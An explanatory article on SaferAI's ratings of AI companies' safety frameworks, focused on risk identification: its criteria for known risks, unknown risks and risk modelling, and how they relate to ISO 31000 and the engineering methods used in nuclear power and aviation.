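# Risk identification in SaferAI's ratings of AI developers

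## What SaferAI rates and where its idea of risk identification comes from

SaferAI is a French nonprofit organisation that works on managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2024 it began publishing ratings of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The ratings measure how well each company manages its models' risks. The first part of each rating concerns risk identification, which is the process of finding, recognising and describing risks.

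SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, wanted the ratings to set a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*). He also described them as a stopgap until governments make such assessments themselves, and thought public grades might push companies to improve their internal processes. At the time, most of SaferAI's money came from the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

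Since 2025 the ratings have covered only safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) describes the early ones: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024). At the AI Seoul Summit, also in May 2024, more companies promised to write one. The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the loss of human control over an AI system.

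Safety frameworks have since acquired some legal weight, as described in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which sets out SaferAI's current method. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. A California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

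### The design of the rating rounds

In its October 2024 round, SaferAI graded six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and xAI) on three dimensions: risk identification, risk tolerance and analysis, and risk mitigation. The scale ran from 0 (no risk management) to 5 (strong risk management). The raters used everything the companies had made public, including research papers and system cards, which describe a model and the tests the company ran on it. They did not test any models themselves. They assessed, among other things, each company's own red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully or reveal weaknesses.

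SaferAI left internal governance out of that first round. Governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, affects every other part of risk management, so scoring it separately might have counted the same strengths twice. SaferAI planned to add it later and did so in the next round.

That round came out in July 2025 with a new design. SaferAI now read only the safety frameworks, and it scored them on 65 criteria from 0 to 100%, as Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). There are four dimensions with equal weight, so risk identification makes up 25% of the total, the figure on the score sheet that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published. The other three dimensions are these:

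- **Risk analysis and evaluation** asks whether the company states the highest level of risk it will accept, its risk tolerance, and turns that into measurable thresholds.
- **Risk treatment** covers the safeguards themselves, from protection against theft of the model to limits on misuse, and whether the company keeps checking that they work.
- **Risk governance** concerns who makes decisions about risk, who oversees and audits them, and what the company tells outsiders.

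Stelling and colleagues apply this design to the twelve companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

SaferAI rates only companies' frameworks and excludes their other public documents. It argues that a framework is a formal commitment to continuing practice, while a system card or research paper may only record what a company did once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming, a search for unforeseen risks, in 2022. If the practice is missing from the company's current framework, a rater cannot tell whether it continues or was an experiment that ended. SaferAI also wanted a fairer comparison, because large companies publish far more than small ones and system cards vary in depth even within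 one company.

The change affects which companies SaferAI rates as well as what counts towards a rating. SaferAI rated Mistral AI as one of six companies in 2024 but left it out of the later twelve because the company had promised a framework and not published one. The 2024 grades and 2025 percentages also rest on different evidence, so comparing them is a poor way to measure a company's progress. SaferAI intends to keep the newer method fixed, which should make later comparisons more reliable.

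Each of the 65 criteria comes with a checklist of things the framework should contain, and the rater picks one of seven scores:

| Score | What the framework offers on the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement with almost no detail |
| 25% | Limited information, with some sign that the company has begun to think about implementation |
| 50% | A structured approach and evidence of partial implementation, with important gaps |
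| 75% | Substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail and a mature approach that takes in unusual cases |
| 100% | An exemplary treatment of every aspect |

The steps between scores are smaller near the two ends of the scale because the authors thought it more important to distinguish no mention of a practice from a brief one than to make fine distinctions in the middle. The score descriptions refer to implementation, but the raters see only the company's framework. A score of 50% therefore records a practice that the company describes but nobody has confirmed.

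SaferAI gives "we will" a higher score than "we may consider", because a framework is supposed to let outsiders examine a company's plans before the risk arrives. For some criteria, a company can get full marks in more than one way, for instance by having outside experts do work that it does not do itself. SaferAI averages the criteria, weighted by how important it judges each to be, so a dimension can score 17% or 32% even though no single criterion can.

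One researcher gave the initial scores for risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment, and another gave those for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. Rating twelve companies on 65 criteria required 780 judgements, and SaferAI published its reasoning for each, along with the passages it relied on. The authors concede that reasonable evaluators could disagree about the boundary between scores, such as 25% and 50%. They also call the criteria an aspirational benchmark. Full marks would require the kind of risk management that is normal in nuclear power or aviation, which took decades to develop, and the authors do not suggest that an AI company could reach that standard today.

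### From general standards to SaferAI's criteria

The term "risk identification" is much older than the ratings. Its best-known definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO 31000 is its general risk management standard for organisations of any kind. The first edition, from 2009, defined risk identification as the "process of finding, recognizing and describing risks", a phrase taken from ISO's separate vocabulary guide. The definition appears in ISO's marked-up comparison of the 2009 and 2018 editions. The second edition no longer includes the term in its list of definitions, but its description of the step's purpose uses nearly the same words.

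In ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the current text of ISO 31000, risk identification comes first, followed by risk analysis, in which the organisation tries to understand the nature of each risk and, where appropriate, its size. In risk evaluation, it compares the results with criteria it set beforehand to see where it needs to act. It then treats the risk, which may mean removing the source, making the event less likely, reducing its consequences, or knowingly accepting the risk. ISO adds that people usually draw the process as a sequence but repeat it in practice.

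Tzvi Raz and David Hillson compared a number of risk management standards in 2005 and found five common steps: planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and control and monitoring. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from this review. Its six authors, all but one of whom were at SaferAI when they wrote it, set out to adapt the practices of older industries to AI. The 65 criteria are explicitly derived from their framework, and the 2024 ratings were based on an earlier version that did not include governance.

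They sort the material into four components, which later became the rating's four dimensions. The table shows where each piece of work falls in each scheme. The column for Raz and Hillson follows Campos and colleagues' summary.

| Task | ISO 31000 (2018) | Raz and Hillson (2005) | Campos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | Scope, context and criteria | Planning | Risk analysis and evaluation |
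| Finding risks and their sources | Risk identification | Identification | Risk identification |
| Working out scenarios of harm | Mostly risk analysis | Identification | Risk identification |
| Estimating how likely and how severe a risk is | Risk analysis | Analysis | Risk analysis and evaluation |
| Choosing and applying safeguards | Risk treatment | Treatment | Risk treatment |
| Checking that safeguards still work | Monitoring and review | Control and monitoring | Risk treatment |
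| Assigning roles and responsibilities | The organisation's wider framework | Planning | Risk governance |

Campos and colleagues make governance a separate component because there is little AI regulation and AI risk management is still young. In doing so, they follow the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, which also treats governance separately.

The link between SaferAI's criteria and ISO 31000 is less direct than their shared vocabulary suggests. The criteria come from Campos and colleagues, who cite "ISO/IEC, 2009" for their definition of risk identification. Their reference list shows that this is IEC/ISO 31010 (IEC, *Risk management*, 2009), a supporting standard for ISO 31000 that catalogues assessment techniques. A 2019 edition has since replaced the 2009 one.

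Campos and colleagues also changed the definition of risk identification. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2011), a national edition with the same text as IEC/ISO 31010, defines it as "finding, recognizing and recording risks". Campos and colleagues define it as "identifying risks and understanding their nature", and by nature they mean the sources of a risk and the scenarios in which it does harm. ISO 31000 gives understanding the nature of a risk, in almost the same words, as the purpose of the next step, analysis.

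### Two departures from ISO

The difference in wording affects the scores because SaferAI counts risk modelling as part of identification. Risk modelling means setting out step by step how a model's abilities or tendencies could lead to real harm. Nuclear engineers do something similar with event trees, which trace the consequences of an initial failure, and fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes. Campos and colleagues place both under identification and recommend them as patterns for AI developers, while IEC/ISO 31010 places them under analysis, as ways to estimate probability.

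The boundary between identification and analysis has never been sharp, though. In the first edition of ISO 31000, ISO (2009) told organisations to consider "possible causes and scenarios" during identification, but the second edition mentions scenarios under analysis instead. Alaga and colleagues, who had no part in SaferAI's scheme, also put threat models (the companies' usual name for risk models) under identification. Campos and colleagues have developers build the scenarios during identification, then use the probabilities for each step to help set thresholds during analysis. SaferAI's choice to put scenarios under identification is defensible, but it means that a company can have a long and sensible list of risks and still score badly on identification because it published no scenarios.

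SaferAI also differs from ISO on what counts as a risk. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are the organisation's own and the effect can be good or bad. For an AI company, a rival's better product or a missed opportunity would be a risk in this sense. SaferAI is concerned with harm to society, such as deaths from a biological weapon or damage from cyberattacks, whether or not the company itself is harmed. ISO's definition allows a company to make public safety one of its objectives but does not require it.

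Because the harm in question is to the public, it also matters who decides how much risk is acceptable. ISO leaves this to the organisation, which should consider its obligations and the views of those affected. Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle decide, through a democratic process. Their model is aviation, where the US regulator, not the manufacturer, set the limit for catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. They ask AI companies to state their own risk tolerance only because no regulator has yet set one.

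### Why identification comes first

In the framework of Campos and colleagues, every later step depends on the list of risks. For each risk, the developer should define a measurable warning sign, called a key risk indicator, and the level at which the developer must act. Each such level has a required standard of protection, which the developer tracks with a key control indicator. In their invented example, if a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the company must protect the model against theft to a specified security level, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If the company cannot reach that level of protection, it must pause development.

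If nobody at the company had thought of cyberattacks, it would have no test, threshold or required level of protection for them, and nothing in the rest of the procedure would reveal the omission. ISO warned of this in 2009, when it called comprehensive identification critical because a risk missed at this stage "will not be included in further analysis".

Older industries could partly make up for such gaps by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI companies can do the same, because some of the possible harms are irreversible or very large, and a model's abilities may improve quickly and unpredictably, before anyone has built the safeguards. Campos and colleagues therefore want most of the work done before the final training run, when there is still time to put slow measures such as strong security in place and no pressure from a release date. The search for unforeseen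 risks has to wait until the training phase, when there is a model to examine. If it finds anything important, the developer should revise the scenarios and thresholds.

In 2024, SaferAI complained that companies had skipped this groundwork. It found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made no explicit reference to the risk management literature and had no systematic process for identifying risks. It also faulted them for not defining a risk tolerance or assessing risk quantitatively or semi-quantitatively.

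Researchers outside SaferAI have since made related criticisms. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) observes that company frameworks often don't even define risk explicitly, whereas international standards emphasise systematic and comprehensive identification. The glossary of Campos and colleagues has no entry for "risk" either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise finds that safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management. But it adds that giving companies an existing standard to follow is not straightforward, because most risk management standards written specifically for AI predate today's general-purpose systems and were intended for narrower ones.

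## How the rating tests for known and unknown risks

SaferAI scores risk identification on three criteria: known risks (1.1), unknown risks (1.2) and risk modelling (1.3). Criteria 1.1 and 1.2 concern which risks a company lists. As in the rest of the rating, SaferAI considers only the company's published framework.

### Known risks

Campos and colleagues want developers to list the risks found in the existing literature, including taxonomies, which sort AI risks into categories. They suggest the AI Risk Repository, a public database that gathers risks from many earlier taxonomies, and a taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. A developer may leave out a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and must document the reason.

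SaferAI turned this into two scored questions. One is how well the framework covers the main risks in the literature. For chatbots, these include:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- manipulation
- AI that carries out AI research by itself
- loss of control, which the company should break down further, for instance into deception and autonomous replication (a model copying itself and keeping itself running)

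Citing the taxonomies earns extra credit, but the rating's own list of risks is much shorter than theirs. Weidinger and colleagues also cover discrimination, privacy leaks and misinformation, and a company could apparently get full marks without mentioning any of them. Cohere's framework addressed discriminatory outputs, insecure code and child sexual abuse material, but scored only 10% for coverage. This narrower focus fits the purpose of safety frameworks, but it means "known risks" in the rating are mostly known catastrophic risks.

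The rating also checks whether a company justifies leaving out any risks. SaferAI's checklist is looser here than the rule of Campos and colleagues. A company can cite the literature or scientific consensus, its own threat modelling if it is open about that work, or named outside experts who give their reasons. It earns more credit if it says which risks it might add later and exactly what would make it add them. The looser checklist is more workable because scientists agree on so little about these risks that hardly any exclusion could meet the original rule.

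A company that covers every listed risk and breaks down loss of control has no exclusions to justify, so it should automatically satisfy the checklist on exclusions. The scores are not always consistent with this. Stelling and colleagues found that only Google DeepMind covered all four of the domains they suggest, and that it also broke loss of control down into one subcategory, instrumental reasoning (working out intermediate steps towards a further goal). They still gave it 10% for exclusions, perhaps because they thought a single subcategory was not enough. They also credited Amazon with covering CBRN weapons but then listed nuclear and radiological risks as missing.

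### Reasons for leaving a risk out

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, left out radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication. Stelling and colleagues quote its explanation that studies of whether such capabilities will arise and cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Cohere gave the example of research on biological weapons, which it said covers access to information, leaves out the other steps an attacker would need, and doesn't systematically compare language models with the internet. Cohere therefore considered only risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

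Cohere's complaint about the research may be fair, but it does not justify the exclusion. Weak studies leave the size of a risk uncertain, and Campos and colleagues allow a risk to be excluded only when there is agreement that it is negligible or does not apply. Cohere also did poorly on SaferAI's looser test. The raters wanted it to cite the studies it criticised, and they found nothing on what would make it reconsider.

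Cohere assessed harms in the settings where its business customers use its models, and acknowledged that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. It could have made a better argument by trying to show that its models were too weak, or its customers too closely controlled, for these dangers to arise. Outsiders could have examined that claim because it would have been about Cohere's own products.

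Anthropic gave a similar reason for leaving persuasion out of the May 2025 version of its policy, saying the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". But it said it was consulting experts on persuasion, and it named cyber operations as a capability it would investigate and that might need stronger safeguards. SaferAI gave Anthropic 25% for exclusions, compared with Cohere's 10%, but noted that Anthropic gave no reason for omitting loss of control.

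OpenAI and Meta instead published tests that a risk must pass before the company tracks it. OpenAI's framework has five:

- **Plausible:** there is a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** the company can build or adopt evaluations that track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
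- **Net new:** the same attacker could not cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

Meta's four tests are nearly the same, but they don't include a separate test of measurability. Stelling and colleagues approve of such tests but object that neither company explains why the risks it left out fail them.

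The objection applies to Meta, whose framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear or radiological weapons, persuasion, loss of control or automated AI research. OpenAI used almost the same tests and did track AI self-improvement. The two companies evidently judged that risk differently, and Meta published no reasoning to explain why.

The objection is only partly right for OpenAI. The company moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of "research categories", which it studies but does not measure at each major release. It explained that much of the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. SaferAI praises this explanation in its detailed notes.

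OpenAI said only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without naming the criterion they failed. If persuasion was excluded because nobody can measure it, a better evaluation would put it back on the list, but no evaluation would do so if the harm is not severe enough. SaferAI also questions the measurability test itself, since a danger can exist even when a company has no way to measure it.

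### Open-ended red teaming

Criterion 1.2 covers the search for unknown risks, as in open-ended red teaming, where testers have no fixed list of dangers and must recognise new ones when they come across them. Most red teaming looks for a known danger. For example, biologists might test whether a model will give step-by-step help with a particular pathogen.

Campos and colleagues want both a company's own staff and outsiders to search its models for hazards. The testers need a systematic method, the expertise to recognise hazards, and enough time, resources and access to the model. Campos and colleagues recommend OpenAI's document describing its testing of GPT-4o as a starting point for the method. They also want companies to promise not to interfere with or suppress outsiders' findings, because outsiders may notice things that staff have overlooked.

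SaferAI's checklist keeps most of these conditions. The company must commit to a search before release, describe the testers' expertise, time, resources and access, and explain why these are adequate. The checklist places the promise not to suppress findings under risk treatment, where every company scored zero for it.

To earn credit under criterion 1.2, a company has to say that it is looking for unknown risks. SaferAI gave no credit for OpenAI's "deep dives", which can include red teaming by human experts, because their purpose is to check whether a model has crossed a threshold for a danger that OpenAI already tracks. Amazon received 10%, the highest score of any company, for saying that its red teamers are critical in "surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities", although it did not commit to searching for unknown risks.

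Meta's zero is more debatable. Stelling and colleagues write that its framework contains no procedure for identifying new risks before release. Yet under risk modelling they quote Meta committing to run a threat modelling exercise in advance for any model likely to go well beyond the current frontier, to see whether it "may pose novel risks". Meta also describes workshops where experts look for new catastrophic outcomes. None of this requires anyone to probe an actual model, so it is not red teaming. But the checklist requires only a dedicated internal process, which Stelling and colleagues say elsewhere could be as simple as a literature review, so Meta seems to deserve some credit.

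### The long-context example

SaferAI's definition of unknown risks covers both new kinds of catastrophe and new routes to a catastrophe already on the list. Campos and colleagues give an example of a new route that involves context length, the amount of text a model can take in at one time. A model with a short context can help make a biological weapon mainly through what it learned in training. If the context is long enough, the model can pick up the dangerous knowledge from documents the user supplies.

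They give the example in a few lines, and this version adds detail. Suppose a company's risk model for biological weapons assumes that an amateur asks an AI system for facts it remembers from training. The company removes the most dangerous papers from the training data, quizzes the system about them and finds that it cannot answer. Under this risk model, the result is reassuring. An open-ended red team then gives the system several hundred pages of technical papers and asks it to plan an experiment, which it does competently. The quiz could not have revealed this ability, because the company gave the system no documents.

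The company must then decide how seriously to take the finding. Campos and colleagues propose triaging findings in stages, each more thorough than the last, so that the most work goes into those that prove significant. At an early stage, reviewers might draw a fishbone diagram, with the harmful event as the head and its possible causes as the bones. Here the head would be an amateur getting usable help with a pathogen. The bones might include the context length, the public availability of the papers, and a safety filter that checks the user's question but not the attached files.

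If later reviews confirm the danger, the company adds a new path to its risk model, in which the attacker finds the papers and the system reads, combines and explains them. (SaferAI scores whether a framework commits the company to such updates separately, under risk modelling.) The company's tests must now include documents, and removing papers from the training data gives little protection if attackers can get them elsewhere. The risk domain is still biological weapons, so a company that only checked its list of domains would have seen nothing to change.

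### The limits of taxonomies and older methods

Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, who reviewed risk assessment techniques for AI companies in 2023, recommend taxonomies as a way to reduce blind spots, but warn that they take a long time to develop and can give a misleading sense of completeness when they are based on little data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, whose many authors include Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, cites this warning and adds a similar one about databases of AI incidents. Such databases rely heavily on voluntary reports, so they may overrepresent whatever attracts public attention, and they cannot contain harms that have not happened.

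The same paper criticises companies for focusing more on what a model can do and tends to do than on how people get access to it and what they connect it to. The long-context example suggests that a list of risk domains does little to correct this.

Taxonomies are still useful, because a company that works through one is less likely to overlook risks such as manipulation or nuclear weapons. SaferAI also requires an open-ended search. Its weighting is harder to defend, because it counts known risks twice as much as unknown ones.

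Engineers have developed several methods for finding hazards, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes. Each depends on having something definite to start from:

| Method | What the analysts do | What they start from |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter, then look for causes and consequences of the deviation | The intended design and its parameters |
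| Structured what-if technique (SWIFT) | Ask "what if" questions in a group, with guidewords such as timing or amount | Knowledge of how the system should work |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Divide the system into elements and ask how each could fail, and with what effect | A list of elements |
| Fishbone diagram | Work backwards from an event to its possible causes | A harmful event |

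In a chemical plant, a HAZOP team can take the coolant in a pipe and ask what would happen with no flow, more flow or less flow. It is much less clear what to vary in a general-purpose model, because people use it for purposes its developer never specified. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that engineers developed these methods for bounded, predictable systems, and that the complexity and generality of frontier AI make them harder to apply. Fishbone diagrams also require somebody to think of the harmful event first. In the long-context example, the diagram becomes useful only after the red team has noticed something.

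Researchers have begun to adapt the older methods to AI. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) have analysts work through a taxonomy of an AI system's characteristics, such as its capabilities, knowledge and available actions, and trace how each could lead to harm. The taxonomy prompts analysts in roughly the way guidewords do in a study of a chemical plant. Handling unknown risks is still listed as an open problem, however, so SaferAI is asking for a systematic method when the field has not settled on one. The lack of a settled method makes it hard to imagine a company earning full marks, but it does not explain why most companies make no commitment to search for unknown risks.

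### Committing to a search

SaferAI gives a company credit for committing people, time and access to a search for risks that nobody has imagined, whether or not the search finds any.

The requirement to show that these resources are adequate is harder to meet. Testers with a list of dangers can report how much of it they have covered, but in an open-ended search nobody knows how much is left to find, so any choice about the amount of testing is partly arbitrary. A company could still publish how many testers it used and how many weeks they had, which would let outsiders compare its effort with that of other companies.

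OpenAI made a commitment of this kind in its first Preparedness Framework, labelled Beta. The framework described its risk categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a dedicated workstream for "identifying and adding new or nascent categories of risk". OpenAI later removed this commitment, and Stelling and colleagues say that the company would have scored higher on risk identification if it had kept it. The Beta framework is good evidence that a leading company can make such a promise, but it does not show whether the search worked. OpenAI may also have kept looking for new risks after removing the commitment.

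The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires something similar of the companies that sign it. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, requires signatories to always include four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other risks that their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using what they know about the model, similar models and past incidents. They then examine the nature and sources of each risk to decide which ones are systemic, meaning roughly that they could cause large-scale harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that these sources include the model's configuration and context as well as its capabilities.

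The chapter also requires model evaluations to include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. The Code is stricter than SaferAI's checklist on known risks, because it does not let a signatory exclude any of the four named risks, even with a justification. A company whose model was covered by these rules could not leave out nuclear weapons for the reason Cohere gave.

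## How the rating tests risk modelling

Criterion 1.3 concerns how a named danger, such as cyberattacks, could lead to actual harm. "Cyberattacks" is too broad a category to measure, so risk modellers divide the danger into scenarios and each scenario into steps that specify who attacks, what they must do first, what must go wrong next, and how much damage follows. Campos and colleagues want these steps to be discrete and measurable, so that people can estimate how likely each one is and see where a safeguard would help most. In their example, one step might be a criminal group using a language model to find software vulnerabilities.

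### Event trees and fault trees

Both kinds of tree are methods of probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. In an event tree for a broken cooling pipe in a reactor, analysts ask whether the emergency pumps start, and then whether they run for long enough. The tree splits at each question, and every path ends in safety or some amount of damage.

In a fault tree, analysts might begin with the pumps failing to start and trace this to a power cut or a stuck valve. At each point they record whether the failure requires all of the causes below it or only one.

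A fault tree can supply the probability at a branch of an event tree, so engineers can combine the two methods to produce a wide range of scenarios and then estimate how likely and severe each one is.

### A fictional cyberattack

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 criminal groups each try to hold 10 companies to ransom every year, for a total of 200 attempts. A successful attack does $5 million of damage. To succeed, the attackers must get into the network, reach the important systems, and lock the data before anyone notices. The percentage for each step is its chance of success if the previous step worked.

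| Case | Get in | Reach key systems | Lock the data | Whole attack | Successes per year | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 25% | 80% | 2% | 4 | $20 million |
| AI helps with the second step | 10% | 50% | 80% | 4% | 8 | $40 million |
| AI perfects the third step | 10% | 25% | 100% | 2.5% | 5 | $25 million |

Doubling the chance that the second step succeeds doubles the damage. The third step already works 80% of the time, so even perfect AI help with it could raise the total by only a quarter. If AI also let each group make twice as many attempts, the damage in the second case would double again to $80 million, with no further improvement at any step. Defenders could cancel out the AI's help with the second step by halving the chance that attackers get in.

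*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives a similar case, in which modellers find that attackers without a language model rarely manage to navigate large codebases. A developer who knew this would have good reason to test its models for that skill.

### What a company must show

For full marks on criterion 1.3, Stelling and colleagues expect a company to:

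- publish a risk model for every risk domain it has identified, with dangerous details removed, and include the models it decided not to prioritise
- use a precise method, such as event trees or fault trees, and explain how it obtained information from experts
- do further modelling when open-ended red teaming or any other evaluation reveals a new risk or pathway
- rate how severe and how probable each scenario would be without safeguards, publish the ratings, and concentrate on the worst combinations
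- have independent experts review the final models and take responsibility for their opinions, or explain why it relied on its own staff

The company should also publish its list of scenarios and justify its claim to have looked systematically for every pathway.

### Published scenarios and the methods behind them

Meta scored highest on risk modelling. Its framework starts from six catastrophic outcomes, three involving hacking or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons, and describes at least one threat scenario for each. In one scenario, a model carries out an entire attack on a well-defended corporate network, from breaking in to stealing secrets or demanding a ransom. Meta also gives examples of the abilities a model would need. It says it works backwards from each outcome to the possible causes, but does not publish the individual steps. Stelling and colleagues gave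 Meta half marks for both its published scenarios and its method, and suggested using event trees or fault trees to add the missing detail.

Meta's reasoning also has a gap. Meta treats each scenario as essential to a catastrophe, so it concludes that nobody can use a model to cause the catastrophe if the model cannot enable the scenario. That follows only if every route to the catastrophe passes through the scenario. Elsewhere Meta calls its scenarios "potentially sufficient" for the outcome, which leaves room for other routes. A stolen key is sufficient for a burglary, for example, but recovering the key does not stop a burglar who can climb through a window. A fault tree would expose this gap because analysts would have to specify whether the catastrophe needs all of the listed causes or just one. The gap also shows why SaferAI wants companies to look for every pathway.

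xAI published five concrete steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. Stelling and colleagues call this the leading practice in the industry, and the only risk model in any of the frameworks. They gave xAI no credit for its method, however. Readers can see the steps but cannot tell how xAI chose them or what other routes it considered.

In the May 2025 policy that SaferAI rated (replaced in February 2026), Anthropic promised a "compelling case" that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models. Each would combine an attacker, a route, the abilities the attacker needs from the model, and a type of harm. Anthropic also promised to show that it had not overlooked any threat model that posed a substantial risk. This standard is demanding and closer to what SaferAI wants than anything in Meta's framework. But Anthropic published neither the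 threat models nor an explanation of how it would make the case, so outsiders could judge only the promise.

### Ratings without scenarios

Cohere received the highest mark for setting priorities. It rated the likelihood and severity of various harms on a scale from low to very high. For example, it rated insecure code written for a business's developers medium to high for both likelihood and severity, with the severity depending on the flaw and the data involved. These ratings apply to broad harms rather than step-by-step scenarios.

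The mark also seems generous, because SaferAI wants companies to choose their priorities from the full range of scenarios, and Cohere had set aside nuclear weapons and self-replication before it rated anything. A company that excludes scenarios this early can miss the worst harms even if it ranks the remaining ones carefully.

NVIDIA published a formula. It defined risk as likelihood × severity × observability, and then wrote this out in more detail:

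risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The result is a score from 1 to 64. In NVIDIA's example, disinformation scores 49 before safeguards and 5 after them. The safeguards include blocking toxic prompts. Stelling and colleagues object that NVIDIA doesn't explain how it reached these numbers or why a score of 5 is acceptable. The detailed formula also has no separate term for how many people a hazard harms.

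The bigger problem is that the score applies to disinformation as a whole. NVIDIA does not describe who would spread it, what they would need from the model, or how it would reach the public, so a reader cannot tell which step the prompt filter blocks or whether a determined propagandist could get round it. The raters' summary of NVIDIA is inconsistent on this point, listing a "robust risk modeling methodology" among its strengths and "lacking risk modeling" among its weaknesses.

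### New findings and outside reviewers

No company scored above 10% for feeding the results of red teaming into its risk models. Meta got zero because, SaferAI said, it never mentioned evaluations leading to further modelling. Yet Stelling and colleagues quote Meta elsewhere as saying that if a model proves able to enable a threat scenario, this would "trigger a new threat modelling exercise". The exercise would look for remaining barriers on a pathway Meta already knew about, so it does not meet the full requirement. But SaferAI's checklist covers evaluations of any kind, so a zero looks too low.

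Anthropic received half marks for outside validation, as did G42 and xAI. Anthropic said it expected audits to include "independent validation of threat modeling", but it was referring to audits of the security programme that protects its models from theft. An auditor could approve Anthropic's account of how a spy might steal a model without considering how a customer might misuse one to make a weapon.

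SaferAI gave Meta and Amazon less credit for consulting outside experts while developing their threat models, because it distinguishes such advice from validation. An expert who contributes ideas at a workshop may never see the finished model and does not have to defend it.

### Estimating what has never happened

Estimates are weakest for the risks that safety frameworks mainly address, because most of those events have no precedent. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* accepts this and concludes that early risk models must rely heavily on expert judgement. It notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses structured expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. The comparison is limited because nuclear experts judge equipment that has been in use for decades and does not adapt to new safeguards.

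The objection to numerical probabilities has limited force against criterion 1.3, because SaferAI accepts ratings in words as well as numbers. A company that distrusts such probabilities could still describe its scenarios and rank them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats a coherent scenario as a prerequisite for sound numbers in any case.

SaferAI's researchers have since tried to produce the numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps, which they developed mainly on cyberattacks:

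1. Choose representative scenarios. Their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gave 560 possible combinations, which they cut down by looking at past incidents, plausibility, and where AI would help most.
2. Build a model of each scenario from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each step, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, using historical data where possible.
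4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. For now these are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model of a given ability. For example, if a certain coding task were the hardest a model could reliably solve, how likely is it that a criminal group with that model could write a particular type of malware?
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that draws repeatedly from the experts' ranges. The result is a spread of possible outcomes, such as the probability that yearly damage exceeds a given sum.

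In the fifth step, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their answers and may revise them. Since few people know both AI and the relevant risk domain well, Murray and colleagues also experiment with language models as estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts.

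Murray and colleagues tested their review process by sending a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with many past incidents to draw on, and spotting a planted error is easier than estimating an unknown probability correctly. Murray and colleagues claim only that the process works for cyber risks. They note that loss of control has no AI-free level of risk to use as a starting point.

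Adding more steps does not always improve a model either. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, but the modellers may leave out routes that an expert would have considered when judging the attack as a whole. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for different steps, so that their combined estimates describe an attack that could never happen.

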